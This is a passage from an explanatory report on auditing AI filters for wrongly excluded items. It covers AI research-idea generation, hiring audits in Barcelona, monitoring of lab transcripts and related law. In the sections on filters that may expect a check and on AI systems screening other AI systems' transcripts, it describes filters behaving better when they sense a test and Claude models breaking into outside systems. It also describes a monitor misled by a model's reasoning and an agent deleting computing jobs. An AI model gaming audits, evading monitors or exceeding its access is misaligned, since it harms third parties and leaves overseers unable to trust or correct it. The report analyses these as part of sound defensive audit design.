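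It is less clear whether generating more ideas would help. Zhong and colleagues produced up to 17 times as many proposals and found that matching leveled off well below the human level. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for product ideas from GPT-4o. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance from a human idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. But that is only a 12% drop for ten times as many ideas, and an AI idea can get closer in meaning to a human one without proposing the same solution.

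### Whether the missing ideas were any good

An omission matters only if the missing idea was worth having, so eleven reviewers read 192 of the proposals and papers in the *IdeaTaste* study without being told which were which. The table shows their ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely each kind was to succeed.

| | Shared an idea with the other side | Had no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 69 | 72 |
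| AI proposals | 54 | 47 |

The proposals that no researcher had pursued looked weaker than the rest, so they probably weren't great opportunities that people had overlooked. The comparison in the top row matters more for omissions. The papers the agents failed to anticipate looked just as promising as those they matched, so the agents were not simply leaving out bad ideas.

The papers had some advantages in this comparison. Their authors had already done the research and could drop ideas that failed. Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated. The models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models might miss less.

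### Choosing among research proposals

When an AI generates hundreds of ideas, someone has to choose between them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

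Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Most of the other models did about as well as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

Small differences in accuracy matter when a proposal has to win several comparisons. If a laboratory picks one of 16 proposals in a knockout tournament, the best proposal has to win four rounds. If the errors are independent, its chance of winning all four is the accuracy of a single comparison raised to the fourth power.

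| Who makes the comparisons | Accuracy | Chance that the best of 16 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (coin tosses) | 50% | 6% |
| Best model | 60% | 13% |
| Researchers | 77% | 35% |
| Model for two rounds, then researchers | 60%, then 77% | 21% |

A real tournament would include more closely matched pairs than the test did. Before discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs that answered the same question, barely more than chance. Losing to a nearly equal proposal does little harm, though. The models also seem to have a systematic bias, which repeating the comparisons wouldn't correct. They gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were instructed not to.

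That bias would do the most damage when a laboratory asks one question and has a model choose among proposals for answering it. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, the model was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive, but laboratories would face this kind of choice most often.

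Both people and models might do better with more effort. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal and objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. The researchers' preferences may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

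The laboratory can reread a random few of the 15 losing proposals, or even fund one, because they exist in writing, but it can't do either with a proposal that Opus 4.6 never wrote.

### Better experiments and better questions

Models do much better when they can try something and see the result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight machine-learning problems. The model or expert designed the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all, with up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40.

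Clear feedback probably explains part of this success, since the models received a score after each attempt in the main test. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the older Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert level. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts had worked with the scores visible. But research proposals rarely come with a score, so the version with hidden scoring is closer to the situation in *TASTE*.

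The study also had another model search the literature to check 540 of the models' final solutions for originality. It found no major component that was new to the literature, and the experts' solutions had none either. This isn't evidence that models are less inventive than people, but a laboratory can't count on efficient experiments to uncover approaches that everyone has missed.

*TasteVal* gives every participant the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model would choose one worth solving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

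*IdeaTaste* found that agents matched researchers' problems more often than their approaches, but this doesn't show that models are better at choosing problems. The study measured agreement with researchers, who also agreed with one another far more often on problems than on approaches. An agent can also choose a common problem without choosing an important one. If models are weaker at choosing questions, those omissions will be the hardest to detect because, unlike a badly designed experiment, a question that nobody asks produces no poor results for anyone to notice.

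### A narrower range of research

If scientists rely on similar AI tools, the same questions could go unasked across a whole field. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), accepted by *Nature*, examined 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI tools had more successful careers, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. The study suggests AI draws research toward subjects with plenty of data.

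That explanation is plausible, but scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who already work on subjects with plenty of data have more reason to. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect who adopts the tools rather than the tools' effects. Many of the papers also come from earlier eras of AI, when scientists used it to analyze data and not to suggest what to study, so the figures are weak evidence of how much today's AI research assistants narrow the field. A smaller range of topics is also a loss only if the abandoned ones were worth studying, which can't be determined by counting topics.

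Widespread use of AI would also make the omissions harder to measure. Reviewers in the *IdeaTaste* study suspected that 39% of the 2026 papers were AI-generated. They may often have been wrong, but if researchers increasingly use models to choose their topics, future papers will leave out whatever the models leave out. The models' ideas would then appear closer to human research without being any better. To keep an independent standard, some researchers would have to write down their own questions before consulting an AI.

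## Records, independence and legal duties that an audit needs

An auditor can't sample rejected items unless someone has kept a record of them. When staff at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, searched for candidates for a vacancy, their software returned the matching profiles but kept no record of the people it left out. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited five years of the agency's data and could not tell whether the software had passed over suitable candidates.

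### What has to exist before a check

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be evaluated independently and systematically, and lists documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the things that make this possible. The list can be more specific for a filter.

| What the auditor needs | Why |
|---|---|
| The rejected items, as the filter received them | A checker has to judge them, and a converted or shortened copy may lack whatever the filter overlooked |
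| Every item's score, and the cut-off | The auditor can take more of the sample from items near the cut-off and work out what a lower one would recover |
| The filter's version and instructions | An audit result applies only to the filter that made the decisions |
| A log that the filter can't alter | Otherwise nobody can be sure that the list of rejected items is complete |
| A random draw, made by someone other than the operator after the decisions are fixed | Nobody can then correct the sampled items in advance |

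The auditor should first check that the records account for every item. In the running example, 100,000 items went in and 10,000 came out, so the list of rejected items should have 90,000 entries. If it has 89,900, the 100 unlisted items could include all 50 misses.

The timing of the draw matters because misses are rare. A random sample of 3,000 rejected items would contain fewer than two of the 50 misses on average. An operator who knew the sample in advance could usually get a clean result by correcting a few decisions, leaving nearly all the misses in the pool. To prevent this, the auditor can choose the random numbers only after the operator has handed over a digital fingerprint of the whole list, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry.

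A company's own staff can follow these steps, as long as they don't tune the filter on the audit sample. But Verma and colleagues note that organizations rarely share the results of internal audits and that outsiders tend not to find such audits credible. An outsider would have to trust that the company hadn't discarded an earlier sample with worse results.

### If the filter might expect a check

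The audit calculations assume that a filter treats the items an auditor will check the same as any others. A filter built on a capable language model might treat them differently if something in its input suggests a test. Suppose it passes 99% of relevant items when there is such a sign and 80% otherwise. A tester who runs it on a special test collection would measure 99%, while its users lose one relevant item in five.

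A filter that can detect an audit might handle only the audited items carefully. Auditors can largely avoid this problem by sampling decisions the filter has already made in ordinary use. Nobody had chosen which items to check when it made those decisions, so it could do well in the audit only by handling every item carefully. Auditors should also draw samples at unpredictable times, in case the filter is careful only when an audit is likely. Separate software should record the filter's inputs and outputs, because a filter that writes its own log could leave things out of the log too.

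There is some evidence that a model's answers can depend on who it is told will see them. Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 after it attacked real computer systems during a test, and the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This case justifies precautions, but it doesn't show that filters behave the same way, because the model was answering questions about its own conduct rather than sorting documents.

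### AI systems that screen other AI systems' transcripts

AI laboratories use filters to watch their own models. The models produce far more transcripts (records of what they wrote and did) than people can read, so other models, called monitors, read them and pass the suspicious ones on to people. A false exclusion occurs when a monitor clears a transcript that contains serious misconduct.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, summarized in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives detailed figures for the company's internal traffic. Of the two monitors, one sees only the model's output, and the other also sees the prompt.

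| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

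A further stage removes apparent false alarms, and about 50 transcripts a week reach human reviewers. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic where a monitor checks one item in 500. A sample this small can show how common a behavior is, but it will usually miss a rare event.

OpenAI also shows people only the interactions that its monitor of internal coding agents flags as problematic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, less than 0.1% of the traffic goes unmonitored. OpenAI says the monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent runs in about five months and sent people roughly 1,000 conversations, many of them from deliberate tests. At that volume, even a small unmonitored share could include many runs, since 0.1% of 10 million would be 10,000.

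On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but an error in setting up the test environment had given it to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally run automated reviews of evaluations after the fact, on only a sample of transcripts. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, points out that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then, the earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months.

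To save time in the review, Anthropic had an AI agent search for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, then scanned only the roughly 141,000 it found. The search wrongly excluded a batch that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but it is limited evidence that the scan didn't miss any. Even if the four were a random sample of serious incidents, finding all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the scan catches at least 47% of such incidents. They weren't a random sample,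 because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan, and all four happened in tests built by the same partner.

Anthropic's summary of the scan gives no results from a random sample of the 472 million unflagged transcripts. Even if a random sample of 3,000 contained no incidents, the scan could still have missed up to about 470,000. It would be more informative to plant transcripts of different kinds of incident and count how many get through both stages.

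The monitor can also make the same mistake as the model it is watching. Anthropic tested newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the three incidents from July. The monitors caught two but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to wrongly classify the environment as simulated. Records of network connections would be a more independent check, since the model doesn't write them.

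Even when a monitor catches a problem, people can dismiss it. In separate checks of its model-training tasks, Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

Two other failures show what auditors lose when a record is missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that turned off both the filter for dangerous biological content and the log of what it flagged. This lasted 11 months and affected about 133 million exchanges. The transcripts survived, so Anthropic was able to use Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen from the deliberate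 tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. All of the transcripts they read had been flagged, so this check could reveal false alarms but not misuse that the model had missed.

In the other case, Anthropic wasn't logging an employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and one of the agents it started deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm that.

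Anthropic's agreement with METR lets METR look for incidents in material that the company's searches missed, which meets a condition of independence that a company's own review can't. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. If Anthropic had handed over only the transcripts it considered relevant, METR would have missed whatever the company's search had missed.

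### The audit of Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell's audit, published in August 2026, covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. An employer sends the agency a vacancy. An analyst turns it into keywords and filters, searches the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles returned and sends the employer a shortlist.

A check of the whole process found no statistically significant disparity between men and women. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. When Galdón-Clavell looked at each stage separately, five disparities appeared, three of them in the share of candidates who reached a shortlist.

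| Candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| For full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

In each row, the women's rate is less than 80% of the men's, a common American benchmark for possible discrimination. The fourth disparity was that, in 15 of 20 sectors, women's profiles matched vacancies with lower salaries than men's did. The fifth was that people aged 55 and over did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

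These figures don't show that the agency wrongly excluded anyone. The data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell couldn't compare equally qualified men and women. Older people might be absent because they never registered, because searches excluded them or because someone removed them when preparing the data. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, but the agency kept no record of which filters or keywords they used. A simple search log could have confirmed or ruled out some of these explanations.

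New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor reports each group's selection rate and its *impact ratio*, which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The law doesn't require anyone to examine the rest of the hiring process. Galdón-Clavell argues that such an audit would have cleared the Barcelona system.

What an audit would have found depends on the stage it examined. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. These figures imply an impact ratio of roughly 0.7 in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022. An audit of shortlisting would therefore probably have flagged a gender disparity in 2017 but not in 2022. It would have missed the absence of older people in both years.

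Few employers seem to publish these audits. Galdón-Clavell cites research on 391 employers covered by the New York law, which found that only 5% had posted one. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have been less willing to publish them.

A filter can have a perfect impact ratio and still wrongly exclude qualified people. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 200 in each group are qualified. If the filter passes 100 qualified people from each group and nobody else, its impact ratio is 1, but its recall is 50% because it rejected half of the qualified applicants.

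Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a way to move from comparing group figures to checking individual decisions. The auditor replaces details that reveal an applicant's sex, race or age with those of the more successful group, then rescores the application with the same software. With a cut-off of 70, the audit flags the rejection if the score rises from 66 to 72, but not if it rises from 40 to 48, because the applicant would have failed either way.

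Barach tested this on public census data, treating a high income as a successful application. Reviewers who read the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest would find 55% of the harmful ones, compared with 6% if they chose cases by group membership. The comparison favors the method, because Barach defines a harmful decision as one that this same change would reverse. The method also can't find people whom the filter rejected for other reasons, such as an unusual job title. But it needs only the rejected applications and the software that scored them, so an employer that doesn't keep both loses this way of finding harmful decisions.

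### What the law requires

The EU AI Act classes AI systems used in hiring as high-risk. According to Verma and colleagues, its requirements for such systems include technical documentation, logs and human oversight. None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell reports that amendments agreed in May moved the deadline to December 2, 2027.

When the Act's rules do apply, the logs should make false exclusions easier to find, but the Act doesn't require anyone to look for them by sampling rejected applicants. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months. That may be too short, because Anthropic found its January incident in August and a borrower can take longer than six months to default. The oversight rules require that people can understand, question and override the system's output. A recruiter can do that for rejected applicants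 only if the system shows who they are.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can demand human review and contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. A scoring company therefore can't avoid the rules just because its customer formally makes the decision.

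The same reasoning might apply to a vendor that scores job applicants, if employers rarely look beyond its scores. The ruling can help a person who contests a false exclusion to expose it, without having to show that a whole group did worse. But it doesn't provide an estimate of how many others the system wrongly rejected.

In the United States, the central question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether Workday's software puts older applicants at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs could therefore win without anyone measuring how many good applicants the software rejects, and Workday could win even if the software rejects many good applicants of every age. The lawsuit might still bring out scores and rejection records that would help measure those rejections. Barach's 2026 account only covers the case up to the court's 2025 preliminary certification, which allows other older applicants to join but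 doesn't decide whether the software discriminates.

### Appeals and participatory audits

An appeal can correct a false exclusion, but only if the person knows about it. A rejected borrower usually does, but in Barcelona, analysts searched a database for candidates, so someone whose profile never came up for a vacancy would have had no rejection to appeal. The AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, which at least gives them a reason to ask.

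Even rejected applicants rarely know why they were rejected. Barach mentions the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's first settlement over automated rejection, with the tutoring company iTutorGroup. According to the agency's complaint, a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. The applicant had in effect planted a test item, which few people would think to do and which works only if they guess which detail mattered.

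Appeals are also a poor way to estimate a filter's misses. Suppose an employer's filter rejects 4,500 applicants, 90 of whom deserved an interview. Twenty people appeal, and a reviewer upholds eight of the appeals. Counting successful appeals gives eight misses, while applying the 40% success rate to all 4,500 gives 1,800. People who appeal are probably more confident or better informed than those who don't, so their success rate is a poor guide to how many of the others were wrongly rejected.

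In a *participatory audit*, people who use a system or are affected by it look for problems together. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held three workshops in which 21 people examined search results from Wikipedia. The participants noticed patterns that a relevance score would not have shown, such as how many of the "famous doctors" were dead men. They could see this because they had some idea of which doctors to expect.

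Participants were less critical when the results looked sensible. In the last task, the team altered an unrelated biography so that it rose from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. Participants at first accepted the list and questioned the odd result only after repeated prompting. This error of commission was visible in a list of five results, and people would presumably find it even harder to notice an article the system left out.

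In the better of the two search systems in the workshops, a keyword search chose 100 articles and a language model then ranked them. If the keyword search left out an article, the model could not bring it back. Participants had filters and other controls for the results, but one compared using them to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Participants asked to know what was in the whole collection and where it came from, and wanted a way to report or correct bad results. Another participant, using the example of a pie chart, said that nobody can judge the size of a part without knowing the whole.

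The workshops were small, and the participants were volunteers recruited through one university who were already interested in the subject. But their request is practical. If an operator shows them a random sample of the rejected items along with the results, they can look for exclusions that nobody knew to appeal. In hiring, the sample would have to protect applicants' privacy, and the participants' judgments still wouldn't show who would have done the job well.
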